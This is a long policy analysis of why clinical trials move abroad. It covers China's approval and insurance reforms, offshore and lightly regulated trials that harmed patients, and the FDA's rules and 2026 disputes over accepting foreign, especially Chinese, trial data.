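Both European laws made research harder at home. If companies are looking for lighter rules, a country that relaxes its own should gain trials. India relaxed its trial regulations in the hope of building an innovative drug industry, but Haeussler and Rake (2017) found in *The changing geography of clinical research* that the number of trials there rose only slightly between 2002 and 2012. The number grew much faster in South Korea and China. Across countries that were new to clinical research, local scientific knowledge explained the level of activity better than low costs did. This is evidence against the idea that sponsors just looked for the cheapest place, but it doesn't rule out a role for oversight, because countries with good scientists may also have better regulators.

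China's reforms are a much bigger test. In 2014 its drug regulator received 8,868 applications of all kinds and finished 5,261, leaving a backlog of 18,597 (Jia, Ma and colleagues, *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, 2023). Companies waited about 500 days for permission to start testing a new drug in people.

From August 2015, China's drug regulator charged higher fees and used the money to hire more staff, increasing its reviewers from about 70 to around 800 by 2018. It also published its criteria, let important drugs skip the queue and raised the penalties for faking data. In 2017 it began allowing trials to go ahead if officials raised no objection within 60 days, according to Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom*. By 2021 the average wait was under 100 days.

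Most of the time saved seems to have come from using more reviewers to clear the backlog, not from lighter oversight. The new 60-day limit was still longer than the FDA's 30 days.

Jia and colleagues then tested whether faster approval led to more research by comparing 109 drug categories, since waiting times had fallen much further for some than for others. Between 2018 and 2021, categories whose wait had fallen by an extra 227 days had 51% to 68% more applications to begin trials, depending on whether the researchers adjusted for other differences between categories. There was no such pattern before the reform. These percentages may be too low, because they are the raw coefficients of a model that uses logarithms. The usual conversion gives 67% and 97%.

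This is good evidence that long waits had been holding back Chinese drug development. About half of the extra applications came from companies founded after the reform, and a larger share of applications than before led to a trial. The evidence about the total number of trials in China is weaker, because a company that switched from a slow category to a fast one would count twice, like the trials that moved across the border in the example above.

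### China's larger market

China also changed what its national health insurance paid for. The insurance covers more than 95% of the population, but until 2016 it paid mainly for cheap generic drugs, and patients had to buy most new medicines themselves. The government then began negotiating prices with manufacturers. If a company agreed to cut a drug's price, usually by 50–60%, the drug went onto the National Reimbursement Drug List and the insurance paid for it. Companies sold so much more that their revenue from these drugs doubled on average, and revenue from cancer drugs rose by 500%.

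In *From Free Rider to Innovator*, the economists Panle Jia Barwick, Hongyuan Xia and Tianli Xia compare 332 categories of disease. Trials increased most for the diseases where the list had gained the most drugs, and did not increase after 2015 for those where it had gained none. For cancer, they attribute 43% of the growth in trials to the insurance reform, 24% to scientific knowledge and the return of scientists from abroad, and 19% to venture capital. The insurance reform's share is roughly 439 of the 1,004 trials that China added to its yearly total between 2016 and 2024, according to Stanford SCCEI.

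Faster approvals and all other government policies together account for less than 1%. The same economists estimate that clearing the backlog raised the number of trials by 8%. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the increase was mostly outside cancer or faded once the backlog was gone.

Ederer (2026), in *Discussion of "From Free Rider to Innovator"*, praised an earlier draft but pointed out that the insurance reform coincided with other reforms and that the paper's method of dividing up the growth relies on strong assumptions. One is that the effects of the different causes add up, which they may not. A company gains little from guaranteed sales if its application is stuck behind 18,000 others, or from a quick permit if patients can't afford the drug. If each reform depended on the other, there is no correct way to divide the growth between them. Ederer also asked for margins of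 error, without which it is hard to tell whether the difference between 43% and, say, 30% is meaningful.

Still, both reforms probably had an effect. Jia and colleagues found no significant link between how much a drug category's waiting time fell and how much insurance coverage it gained. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, compared drug trials with vaccine trials for the same diseases, because the insurance negotiations covered drugs but didn't affect vaccines. They estimate that the insurance reform added 0.56 trials per disease each year.

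### Whose trials grew

Few of the new trials had moved to China from elsewhere, even if faster approvals mattered more than Barwick, Xia and Xia believe. Chinese firms accounted for 88% of private-sector growth, while multinationals' activity stayed relatively flat. That activity should have jumped if China's rules had drawn Western research there on a large scale. China's regulator also found that domestic sponsors were behind more than 70% of the drugs in trials, according to Pink Sheet's *First Trials Report Reveals Uneven State of China Drug Development*.

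Liu and colleagues found that the insurance reform had similar effects on domestic and foreign firms, which seems to contradict this. But they measured how firms responded to insurance, not the total number of trials, and foreign firms could have added trials for newly insured diseases while running fewer for others. To the extent that foreign firms did bring trials to China, the result suggests that many did so to reach customers there.

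These findings don't settle whether Western companies moved their first-in-human trials to China, because the mix of trials can change while the total stays flat. Multinationals that wanted to sell a drug in China used to have to repeat trials there. In 2017 China changed its rules to accept foreign data, and in 2019 it approved Amgen's bone cancer drug Xgeva based on a global trial with no Chinese sites, according to Asimov Press. Multinationals should therefore have needed fewer late-stage trials in China. If their total held steady, other trials may have replaced those, and some of the replacements could have been early-stage.

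Small American biotechnology companies are also easy to miss. A Boston start-up's single Phase 1 trial in Shanghai barely changes a count of thousands, and if the company works through a Chinese partner, the trial may be counted as Chinese. Of every 1,000 private-sector trials that China added, about 120 belonged to foreign firms. If a quarter of those were first-in-human trials that would otherwise have needed an IND, that would be only 30 trials, far too few to explain China's rise. But at 20 to 80 people each, between 600 and 2,400 volunteers would have taken a new drug without the FDA first reviewing the plan.

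A better study would follow the same Western companies from before 2015 onward and count their first-in-human trials in China and at home. Their Phase 3 trials could be the comparison group, because the FDA usually sees those results wherever the trial takes place. If early trials moved to China and late ones did not, companies may have been avoiding the FDA's first review, although cheaper and faster recruitment for small trials could produce the same pattern. Jia and colleagues compared kinds of drug, and Barwick, Xia and Xia compared diseases, so neither study can show whether early trials moved more than late ones.

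## Case reports of trials run beyond the regulator's reach

Reports on single trials sometimes show why a sponsor went abroad and what happened to the people who took the drug, because journalists and investigators obtain consent forms, memos and patients' accounts. In a few cases, the people in charge wrote down their reasons for avoiding a rule. More often, the sponsor chose the location for ordinary reasons, and the trial then went wrong because nobody was checking it closely.

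### A herpes vaccine on St Kitts

Between March and August 2016, William Halford of Southern Illinois University tested his own herpes vaccine on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. He ran the trial through Rational Vaccines, a company he had founded with Agustín Fernández, a former filmmaker. American patients flew in for the injections. According to Scientific American's *Most Experimental Drugs are Tested Offshore*, neither the FDA nor the local authorities had given permission, and no safety panel had approved the trial.

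The consent forms openly stated that the trial was ignoring FDA regulations, according to IFLScience's *Shady Herpes Vaccine Trial By Rogue Scientist Could Cost University Millions*. The usual innocent reasons for going abroad don't apply, since herpes is common in the United States and flying patients to an island several times is unlikely to save money. The scientist, the company and most of the patients were American, and only the injections took place abroad.

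KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S* revealed that in 2013 Halford injected at least eight patients in two Illinois hotels, a 15-minute drive from his laboratory. These injections violated American law. Running a trial offshore without oversight from the FDA or an ethics board isn't in itself illegal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump adviser backs offshore testing of herpes vaccine*. American law therefore gave Halford a reason to run his next trial abroad, even though it hadn't stopped him from experimenting on people in Illinois.

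Running the trial abroad did little to help him get FDA approval. KFF Health News pointed out that the trial couldn't support an American application because it lacked ethics approval, so the company would have had to start again to sell the vaccine in the United States. It still raised money there: American businessmen, including Peter Thiel, put $7 million into the research, according to company figures in KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. Thiel invested after the trial, so data that the FDA would reject may still help to persuade investors.

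Halford died in June 2017, about two months before reporters exposed the trial. The university first denied responsibility because he had used a separate company, but its preliminary inquiry then found "serious noncompliance" with its own rules and American regulations, according to KFF Health News' *Unregulated Herpes Experiments Expose Black Hole Of Accountability*. In April 2018, KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* reported that the FDA was looking into possible crimes, citing four people who knew of the inquiry. The FDA would not confirm this to CNN (2018). Fernández had vowed to continue testing offshore, but the company told CNN that it was now taking a more "classical" approach. Three people Halford had injected were suing the company.

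### Placebos that doctors at home would not give

A company can also go abroad to run a trial that ethics committees at home would probably refuse, even while keeping the FDA fully informed. Public Citizen's *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) describes a plan to test Surfaxin, a drug for a potentially fatal breathing disorder, on hundreds of premature babies in four Latin American countries. Half would receive a placebo, although the FDA had already approved four similar drugs that cut deaths by about a third. The company reasoned that babies in those countries didn't get such drugs anyway. In Europe, it planned to give every baby either Surfaxin or a drug already known to work.

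A trial can be much smaller if it compares a new drug with a placebo instead of a proven drug. For example, if 30% of untreated babies die, compared with 20% of those given either drug, then by the usual statistical standards it takes about 290 babies per group to show that the new drug beats a placebo. Showing that it is at most five percentage points worse than the proven drug takes about 1,000 per group.

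The two plans are better evidence of motive than any critic's opinion, because the company and the drug were the same and only the treatment of the comparison group changed. FDA staff discussed the Latin American design in January 2001, in a presentation titled "Is the Developing World the Answer?" Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objected in February, and three months later the company agreed to treat every baby. Outsiders could stop the plan before it hurt anyone because the company had shown it to the regulator first.

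Governments have paid for similar trials. In 1997 Public Citizen listed 18 trials of ways to stop pregnant women with HIV from infecting their babies. All began after a 1994 study found that antiretroviral drugs cut transmission by two-thirds. Every woman in the two American trials could get the drugs, but in 15 of the 16 trials in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, some or all of the comparison group could not. The US government funded nine of those 15. Dozens of babies in the placebo group of a Thai trial caught HIV.

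Defenders of such trials argue that the people on placebo were no worse off than they would have been without the trial, because they couldn't have got the drugs anyway. Researchers may also have a scientific reason to compare a cheap treatment with no treatment in a country that can't afford the standard one. This defence applies better to the HIV trials than to Surfaxin, whose maker presumably hoped to sell it in countries where the proven drugs were already in use.

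### Ordinary trials and bad data

The US National Institutes of Health funded TOPCAT, a heart failure trial that tested a diuretic at sites in several countries. By 2017, according to Scientific American, new evidence suggested that misconduct by investigators at some sites in Russia and Georgia had skewed the results. Such misconduct doesn't benefit an agency that wants to know whether a drug works, because even a good drug can look useless if doctors invent patients or don't hand out the drug. A sponsor can therefore suffer from weak oversight abroad without having looked for it.

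Bad data can also make a drug look better than it is. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, examined nearly 1,300 trials and found that those in developing countries reported more favourable effects on average. Scientific American reports that Dimebon, an Alzheimer's drug, did extremely well in a mid-stage trial in Russia and then failed in the United States, Europe and South America. It also reports that an antidepressant from the company Targacept did well in India and then failed in Europe.

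These two failures are weak evidence about Russian or Indian doctors, because most drugs that reach Phase 3 fail at that stage. Results can also differ between countries for innocent reasons. The blood thinner ticagrelor seemed to help Europeans and harm North Americans, and the FDA concluded the cause was the higher dose of aspirin that Americans took with it.

C. Michael White of the University of Connecticut collected cases of clear misconduct for a 2021 review, which he summarises in UConn Today's *The FDA's Lax Oversight of Research in Developing Countries Can Do Harm*. In one Indian trial, staff falsely told patients that their mania medicine was no longer available, so they could have only the experimental drug or a placebo. Some patients didn't know they were in a trial. In another trial, heart tracings filed under several names were copies of one person's.

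White believes that lower costs, faster recruitment and gaps in FDA oversight drove trials abroad. His cases are good evidence that the gaps let misconduct through, but they don't show that sponsors chose these sites because of the gaps. He also notes that, as trials moved overseas, the share of drugs later withdrawn or given serious new warnings rose from 21% before 2012 to 27% afterwards. But foreign sites already had 78% of the subjects in the applications approved in 2008, so much of the shift came before 2012. His claim that foreign sites are 27 times less likely to be inspected may be due to a misplaced decimal point, since the figure from the inspector general's data is 2.7.

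### Consent and pressure in Latin America

Diana Canessa took her son to a children's hospital in Lima because he had diarrhoea. In The Nation's *The Rise of Unregulated Drug Trials in South America*, she says staff hurried her into signing a form she didn't fully understand. She later learned from television that babies there had received an experimental rehydration drink made with genetically modified rice. The watchdog group that sued on her behalf says the trial data had already been destroyed when a judge asked for it.

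The same article reports that seven babies died in 2008 during a GlaxoSmithKline vaccine trial in a poor province of Argentina, and that their mothers said they hadn't known it was a trial. The complaint about consent would stand whatever caused the deaths, but the article doesn't establish that the vaccine did. Some infants in a large trial among poor families will die of other causes, so only a comparison with the babies who didn't get the vaccine could show whether it was responsible.

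A former employee of Peru's trial regulator also gave The Nation internal papers. In a 2007 memo, the head of investigation reported that a committee would review a controversial HIV trial. A day later he wrote that there were no legal grounds for the review and asked for the trial's approval. The reversal fits the employee's claim that staff came under heavy pressure, but the head of investigation may have changed his mind after rereading the law.

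People who know the region disagree about why companies go there. Miguel Kottow, a Chilean bioethicist, says companies expect its ethics committees to be less strict and less knowledgeable. Agueda Muñoz del Carpio Toia, who chairs an ethics committee in Peru, thinks Peru's regulations are strong and its committees competent, though she wants more vigilance about conflicts of interest. Neither provides a company's own account of how it chose a site.

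### Three deaths in China

In China, a company can apply to the national drug regulator to test a treatment in people for the first time, or doctors at a major hospital can run an investigator-initiated trial, which needs only local review. *Patient death in China gene-editing trial draws fire* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the number of these trials grew 11-fold between 2015 and 2023, to more than 1,000. Those for cell and gene therapies have enrolled over 30,000 people, twice as many as trials under the national regulator, according to an analysis cited in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026).

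In March 2025, doctors at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai treated a six-year-old girl with a rare genetic condition that slowed her development but did not threaten her life. She was the only patient in the trial. Her parents had given $860,000 towards developing the therapy, which was meant to correct a single letter of her DNA. Borrell (2026) revealed in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* that the team infused trillions of viruses carrying the gene editor into her spinal fluid, and that she died of a severe immune reaction seven days later.

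*Shanghai probes gene-editing study after child's death*, in the state-run Global Times, reports the findings of an official investigation. The hospital's ethics committee approved the trial on 2 January, although the researchers had not supplied the extra safety material it had asked for. A report on tests in monkeys was ready in February, but the team didn't promptly tell the doctor in charge of the trial about the warning signs in it. The investigators also found that the girl's family had given cash and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan (some $160,000) to people involved in the research.

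Local officials knew about the death long before the public did. In September 2025 a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600, less than half a percent of what the parents had paid. In February 2026 the lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, published the animal work in the journal Nature without mentioning the girl. Her parents demanded action, and when the university refused to seek a retraction, they went to journalists. The official investigation began only after the story appeared in July. In November, the authorities announced that two researchers had lost their jobs and were barred from science programmes for five years.

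Two more deaths became public that August. One was a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, who had died a year earlier in a gene-editing trial by the Shanghai company HuidaGene. The Straits Times' *Child died in Chinese biotech firm’s gene editing trial* reports that the company disclosed his death after a months-long investigation by STAT News. HuidaGene says the death went through the hospital's reporting process on time and, according to The Standard's *Second child dies in gene-editing trial in China within months*, that it had informed regulators.

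The third patient, a man in his 50s with the autoimmune disease systemic sclerosis, died in March 2026 after a RiboX treatment that reprograms immune cells inside the body. He also had other serious illnesses. In August the FDA cleared a RiboX therapy for an American trial. The company told the trade news site PharmaVoice that the FDA knew about the death from the investigational new drug (IND) application. RiboX Therapeutics (2026) had already announced that it submitted results from every patient treated in China.

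Two members of Congress cited the three deaths when they urged the FDA to restrict its use of Chinese data. But in the girl's case, a Shanghai family sought out a Shanghai scientist, so the trial had not moved abroad. HuidaGene is also a Shanghai company. RiboX comes closest to the pattern that worries the lawmakers, because it has offices in Shanghai and Massachusetts and tested its therapy on Chinese patients before applying to the FDA. But a company partly based in Shanghai has many reasons to begin there.

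The cases are better evidence of what can happen to patients when companies and doctors can use a more lightly regulated route. China tightened that route in May 2026, before any of the deaths became public. The new rules require researchers to report adverse reactions, limit trials to top hospitals and ban charging patients for a treatment until it has passed an early test of safety and benefit. The limit on hospitals would probably not have saved the girl, because Xinhua was a major hospital with an acclaimed paediatrics department. The ban on charging might have saved her if officials had applied it to her parents' donations.

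### Why nobody can turn these cases into a rate

Almost all of these cases became public because something went wrong and a parent, patient or reporter pursued it. Halford's hotel injections stayed hidden for about four years, until reporters looked into his later trial. If his vaccine had worked and nobody had complained, he might have kept both the injections and the trial secret. White likewise acknowledges that nobody knows how often bad trials go undetected, because sponsors can choose not to disclose them.

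Three known deaths among more than 30,000 people would be about one in 10,000, which is implausibly low for untested treatments, many of them given to very sick patients. There must have been other deaths, though the disease rather than the treatment may have caused most of them. Specialists can also know things that the public doesn't. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Cross (2026, *Three deaths in China shake trust*) that he knew early on about both children's trials and thought they had "all the makings of a disaster".

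These trials also get uneven attention. A tiny herpes trial became national news because Thiel had put money into it, and American politicians have been looking for reasons to distrust Chinese research. McCarthy notes that other countries have similar routes for trials led by doctors, but a death in one of those trials might get only brief local coverage.

### Failures under strict regulators

Defenders of foreign trials can point to many failures in American ones. An Alabama doctor earned $400 for each patient she recruited to a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, and went to prison for faking most of her data. According to The Nation, the FDA then let the manufacturer use foreign results in place of the tainted American ones. In 2009, investigators from Congress's audit office invented a medical device company and asked three American ethics boards to approve its trial, and one did.

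Gene therapy has also killed people under strict regulators. GMWatch's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris* (2026) compares the girl's case with that of Jesse Gelsinger, who died in an American trial in 1999 after researchers failed to disclose its risks. High doses of the kind of virus HuidaGene used have killed boys with Duchenne in trials elsewhere. Giovannoni's *CAR T-cell deaths in subjects with autoimmunity* (2026) reports that three people died in the Swiss company Novartis's trials of a treatment related to RiboX's. A death in a Chinese trial is therefore not by itself evidence that lighter oversight caused it.

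William Haseltine, in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*, accepts that conventional trials also produce deaths. He argues that without a regulator like the FDA, patients lose a full and prompt public account. One American case is comparable to the girl's. Terry Horgan, a 27-year-old with Duchenne, was the only volunteer in a gene-editing study by Cure Rare Disease, a charity his brother had founded to save him. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘We are out on the far edge of experimentation’* (2022) reported the charity's announcement of his death the following month.

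| Patient | Trial | Died | Death became public | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terry Horgan, 27 | Cure Rare Disease, United States | October 2022 | By early November 2022 | The charity announced it |
| Girl, 6 | Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | March 2025 | July 2026 | Her parents went to journalists |
| Boy with Duchenne | HuidaGene, China | August 2025 | August 2026 | The company confirmed it after a press investigation |
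| Man in his 50s | RiboX, China | March 2026 | August 2026 | Press reports |

The large gap between one month and 16 months supports Haseltine. But Horgan's family ran the charity and had good reason to speak, while the scientists in Shanghai had a paper to publish. American researchers with something to hide have also kept quiet, as Halford did about the hotel rooms.

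## How drug regulators decide whether to accept foreign data

The FDA has little power over a hospital in Shanghai or Lima, but it can reject the hospital's results when a company applies to sell a drug in the United States. Regulators set data-acceptance rules for when they will rely on results from outside their territory. The American rule matters most for non-IND foreign studies, which companies run abroad without an investigational new drug application (IND), because the FDA can judge these only afterwards.

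### What a company has to show

Section 312.120 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions for accepting foreign trial data, and the FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) gives the agency's reasons for them. A company can use a foreign trial to support a marketing application or an investigational new drug (IND) application for further trials in the United States. For example, it can run a drug's first human trial in China and use the results to seek FDA permission for a larger trial in Boston.

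The trial must be well designed and well conducted, and follow good clinical practice (GCP). The ethics committee has to keep reviewing the trial after approving it, and the investigators have to obtain and document each subject's consent, except in some life-threatening emergencies. The FDA must also be able to inspect the site to check the data if it decides it needs to.

To show that the trial met these conditions, the company sends the FDA a file that covers:

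- the investigators' qualifications and the research facilities
- the protocol and results, plus hospital records if the FDA asks for them
- what the drug contained
- the name and address of the ethics committee, and what it decided
- how the investigators obtained consent, and what subjects received for taking part
- how the company monitored the trial and trained the investigators

If the trial is meant to show that the drug works, the company must also show that the trial was adequate and well controlled. Simply stating that it followed the international GCP guideline is not enough.

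Still, much of the file is the company's own account. Until 2008, companies had to submit the names and qualifications of the ethics committee's members. Some commenters objected that committees kept these private, so a company now only has to state that the committee was properly constituted and keep the names on file. The FDA also doesn't require the host country to approve the committee. The Shanghai committee that approved a fatal gene-editing trial without the safety material it had asked for could probably have met these requirements.

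Inspection is the stronger check. If a foreign privacy law stops a company from sharing patients' records, the company and the FDA have to agree on another way to verify the data. The FDA can also consider inspections by foreign regulators. If it can't validate the data at all, it won't accept the trial as support for the application.

The company must submit the trial anyway. The FDA examines data even from trials that broke the rules, because they may show that a drug is dangerous. A badly run trial can therefore count against a drug but not in its favour, unless the FDA waives a requirement in the interest of public health.

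### From the Declaration of Helsinki to good clinical practice

From 1975 until 2008, the FDA required these trials to follow either the Declaration of Helsinki or the laws of the country where they took place, whichever protected subjects better. The declaration contains ethical principles for medical research and was written by the World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations. The FDA kept using the 1989 version even after the association revised it.

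The US government objected to two paragraphs in the 2000 version of the declaration. One said that researchers should compare a new treatment with the best existing one, and use a placebo only where no proven treatment existed. The other said that everyone in a trial should afterwards get the best treatment the trial had identified. According to the FDA, the placebo paragraph set a different standard for trial design from American law, and access to treatment after a trial was a health policy matter outside the agency's job. The FDA also didn't want its regulations to refer to a document that others could change. It argued that GCP would do more for data quality, because the declaration condemns badly run trials without explaining how to run a good one.

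Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had fought the plan to give premature babies a placebo, opposed the change. The FDA received 32 comments on its proposal. Critics argued that dropping the declaration would leave people in poor countries less protected, and that regulators and drug companies from rich countries had written the GCP guideline. They also pointed out that the guideline did not address conflicts of interest or require anyone to publish results. Several suggested that the FDA could require researchers to follow both the declaration and the guideline.

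The FDA replied that its definition of good clinical practice already required companies to protect subjects' rights, safety and well-being, and that other American rules covered conflicts of interest and the publication of results. It added that trials inside the United States had never had to follow the Declaration of Helsinki.

The critics had a point about placebos. Even the 1989 version of the declaration stated that every patient in a study, including those in the control group, should be assured of the best proven treatment. By dropping the declaration, the FDA removed the clearest text in its rules against giving patients abroad a placebo instead of a proven drug. But that text had not been much of a barrier, since FDA staff had discussed such a trial in 2001, when the declaration was still in the rules.

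The new rule took effect on 27 October 2008 and seems to have changed little for most companies. The FDA interviewed seven that had submitted non-IND foreign studies between 1998 and 2001, and all of them already followed GCP. They expected the extra paperwork to take 18 to 32 hours per trial, which would cost less than $1,000 at the FDA's figure of $30 an hour.

### Did the 2008 rule open the door?

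Bollyky told Congress in July 2026 that this rule allowed data from non-IND foreign studies, and that developers then eagerly took the opportunity to run early trials abroad.

Under the old rule, the FDA already accepted foreign trials conducted outside an investigational new drug application (IND), in support of both INDs and marketing applications. It estimated that companies were running about 575 such trials a year for eventual submission. The estimate drew on its finding that up to 15% of the trials in applications for new drugs approved between 1995 and 1999 took place outside an IND. The FDA received plans for about 3,250 IND trials a year. If these were the other 85%, the total was about 3,825, leaving 575 outside an IND. The true number may have been lower, because 15% was the upper limit, but it was clearly not zero.

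Foreign trials under INDs had also been growing for decades. According to the same document, there were 41 foreign investigators in INDs in 1980, 271 in 1990 and 4,458 in 1999. In the inspector general's audit, 80% of the applications the FDA approved in fiscal 2008 contained foreign data. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, almost four weeks before the new rule took effect.

The rule also did not make foreign trials cheaper or easier in general. Companies had to document slightly more than before. The rule did relax the restrictions on placebos, but that matters mainly in later trials that compare treatments, because first-in-human trials mainly test how much of the drug people can tolerate.

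Bollyky's claim might still hold for first-in-human trials, because nobody has published a yearly count of how many companies ran trials abroad without an IND. The 80% figure can't settle this, since it comes from applications for drugs that had completed every phase and includes foreign sites working under INDs. A small company may also have found GCP easier to rely on than the declaration, because contract research organisations (CROs) already offered GCP in many countries, whereas a lawyer had to compare the declaration with local law. China adopted the international GCP guidelines after 2017, which made it easier for a company to argue that a Chinese trial met the FDA's standard.

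That would mean the 2008 rule helped later growth but didn't trigger it. If companies had responded to the rule right away, early trials in China should have surged in 2009 or 2010. By Bollyky's own account, China opened to multinational trials only in 2015 and sped up its approvals from 2018. The FDA could test his claim by counting how many new INDs relied on an earlier foreign trial in people each year since about 2000.

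A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The FDA's willingness to accept foreign data, which long predates 2008, makes a trial abroad more valuable to a company that wants to sell in the United States. Refusing the data would remove only some of that value. Bollyky points out that small companies also use early trials to choose between compounds and to attract licensing deals, and a buyer may be satisfied with data that the FDA would reject.

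### Approval on foreign data alone

A company that seeks approval using only foreign data must meet further conditions under section 314.106 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Investigators of recognised competence must have run the trials. The FDA must be satisfied that the data are valid, and it inspects the sites if necessary. The data must also be "applicable to the U.S. population and U.S. medical practice" (regulation quoted in Foley Hoag's *When FDA Oversees Trials Overseas*, 2026).

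This last condition was decisive for sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly. The companies based their application on a trial of 397 patients, all in China. Adding sintilimab to chemotherapy delayed the growth of the cancer compared with chemotherapy alone. But American doctors already gave most such patients chemotherapy with Keytruda, a similar drug that had been shown to prolong life. They couldn't tell from the trial whether sintilimab was better or worse than Keytruda. The trial's main measure was how long the cancer took to grow, not how long patients lived. The companies had not consulted the FDA about the design.

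In February 2022, the FDA's cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run further trials to show that the results applied to American patients. In March, the agency declined to approve the drug. Bollyky told Congress that the advisers had "recently rejected" data from a single foreign country, but the vote was more than four years old by then. The regulation doesn't prohibit such data.

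The FDA has since approved penpulimab based partly on a Phase 2 trial that took place only in China, according to Goodwin. Penpulimab treats nasopharyngeal cancer, which is fairly common in southern China and rare in the United States. Recruiting enough patients for a large American trial would have been hard, so the FDA had a better reason to accept Chinese data than it had for a common lung cancer.

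Companies are now trying to confirm Chinese trial results in patients elsewhere. BioSpace's *Summit, Merck must navigate new regulatory terrain in China-first cancer landscape* describes ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Akeso and its American partner Summit. In a Phase 3 trial in China, the drug reduced the risk of cancer progression or death by 49% compared with Keytruda. Investors doubted that the result would hold elsewhere until July 2026, when Summit reported encouraging results from North American and European patients in a global trial. Merck will also have to repeat its Chinese partner's lung cancer results in a global population.

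The applicability condition brings some trials to the United States and Europe, but mostly large, late-stage ones. A company can still run its first-in-human trial in China and add American patients in Phase 3.

### The dispute over Chinese data in 2026

In April 2026, the House Appropriations Committee called for a ban on using clinical data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to support investigational new drug (IND) applications, which companies file for permission to test a drug in people. Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* explains that the proposal was in the report accompanying a spending bill, not in the bill itself, so it would not be binding even if Congress passed the bill. The committee wanted the ban to start one year after enactment. It argued that Chinese sites were beyond the FDA's inspection authority, although the FDA has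 inspected some of them.

The committee wanted to stop the FDA from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" the data, which could make the agency miss safety warnings. Under existing rules, an IND must summarise what happened when people took the drug before, including in other countries. Suppose four of 20 volunteers in Shanghai suffered liver damage. If the FDA had to ignore that trial, it might let an American one start at the same dose. The committee presumably meant to exclude only data that help a company's case, but it didn't make an exception for warnings. It also didn't include marketing applications, so the FDA could still use Chinese data in deciding whether to approve a drug.

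A ban might not bring trials back to the United States, either. Hogan Lovells suggested that companies consider moving early trials to the European Union or Australia, and that those relying on Chinese data consider filing their INDs before any ban began. In Australia, a company can give the first dose within five or six weeks, without the drug regulator first reviewing the data, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*. A ban could therefore move a trial from a country where the national regulator reviews it to one where only an ethics committee does. American inspectors might find the Australian site easier to visit, but volunteers would still take the drug before the FDA knew about the trial.

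Republicans John Moolenaar and Ben Cline, the two members of Congress who cited the three deaths in Chinese trials, proposed a different test in a letter of 20 August. They urged the FDA to reject Chinese data for INDs and marketing applications unless it had audited the trial site in person within the previous 12 months. This would at least give hospitals a way to qualify. But it would in effect bar data from almost every Chinese hospital unless the FDA inspected far more sites there than it had in recent years.

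Four senior FDA officials responded on 2 September with an editorial whose title begins *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional*, according to Applied Clinical Trials. They did not name China, and wrote that many foreign institutions produce excellent data. BioSpace reported that they promised more resources for foreign inspections, better training for reviewers and earlier talks with companies about where their data came from. They were particularly concerned about Phase 1 trials in places where political conditions or human rights abuses make it hard to know whether people consented freely. They wrote that companies relying on sites the FDA could not inspect should "think again".

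The officials announced that they would enforce the 2008 rule more actively, without adding any conditions to it, and would tell the public more about what inspectors found. According to Goodwin, this includes disclosing when a site refuses access or insists on an agreement that the FDA can't sign, such as one endorsing unrelated political principles.

Such a case became public in November. In *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chairs, accused a military hospital in Beijing of obstructing the agency. According to IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026), the committee alleged that in 2021 and again in 2024, an investigator at the hospital required inspectors to recognise China's claims over Taiwan. If this is accurate, the FDA could refuse the hospital's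 data without a new law, because the 2008 rule already requires that the agency be able to inspect a site before accepting its data.

The committee published the allegation alongside a longer report, announced in *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026). IANS reports that the committee recommended banning data from Chinese military hospitals and from sites in Xinjiang, and exploring penalties for applications that involve therapies developed through early trials in China. These recommendations did not change the law. The committee also announced that AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly, Merck and Pfizer had agreed to start no more trials at hospitals run by the Chinese military. The companies can still run trials at civilian hospitals in China.

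### Operation TrialBlazer

In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services also announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms meant to persuade companies to start early trials in the United States (Gardner, 2026, *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*). One part is a pilot programme to speed up investigational new drug applications (INDs), which the FDA formally launched on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

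In the pilot, a company works with an approved adviser, which can be an academic medical centre, a contract research organisation or a regulatory consultant. According to Mondaq, the adviser reviews each part of the application and makes written recommendations. The company then submits the animal data, manufacturing information and trial plan one at a time, and the FDA comments on each before the company submits the next. At present, a company usually submits everything together and may discover only then that an animal study is missing.

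The FDA thinks clearer requirements at this stage could save six to 12 months. It is keeping its 30-day review and its power to stop a trial, but hopes to settle most problems before the 30 days begin. That approach is sensible because the review itself accounts for little of the delay.

Whether the pilot weakens oversight depends on what the FDA stops requiring. A company that learns early which animal studies it needs can save months without added risk to volunteers. If the FDA drops some of those studies, volunteers may face more risk. The House appropriators who proposed the data ban also told the FDA to reduce its IND requirements and to study an Australian-style notification scheme, according to *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*, an opinion article in BioSpace. Competition from abroad can thus lead a government to relax its own rules.

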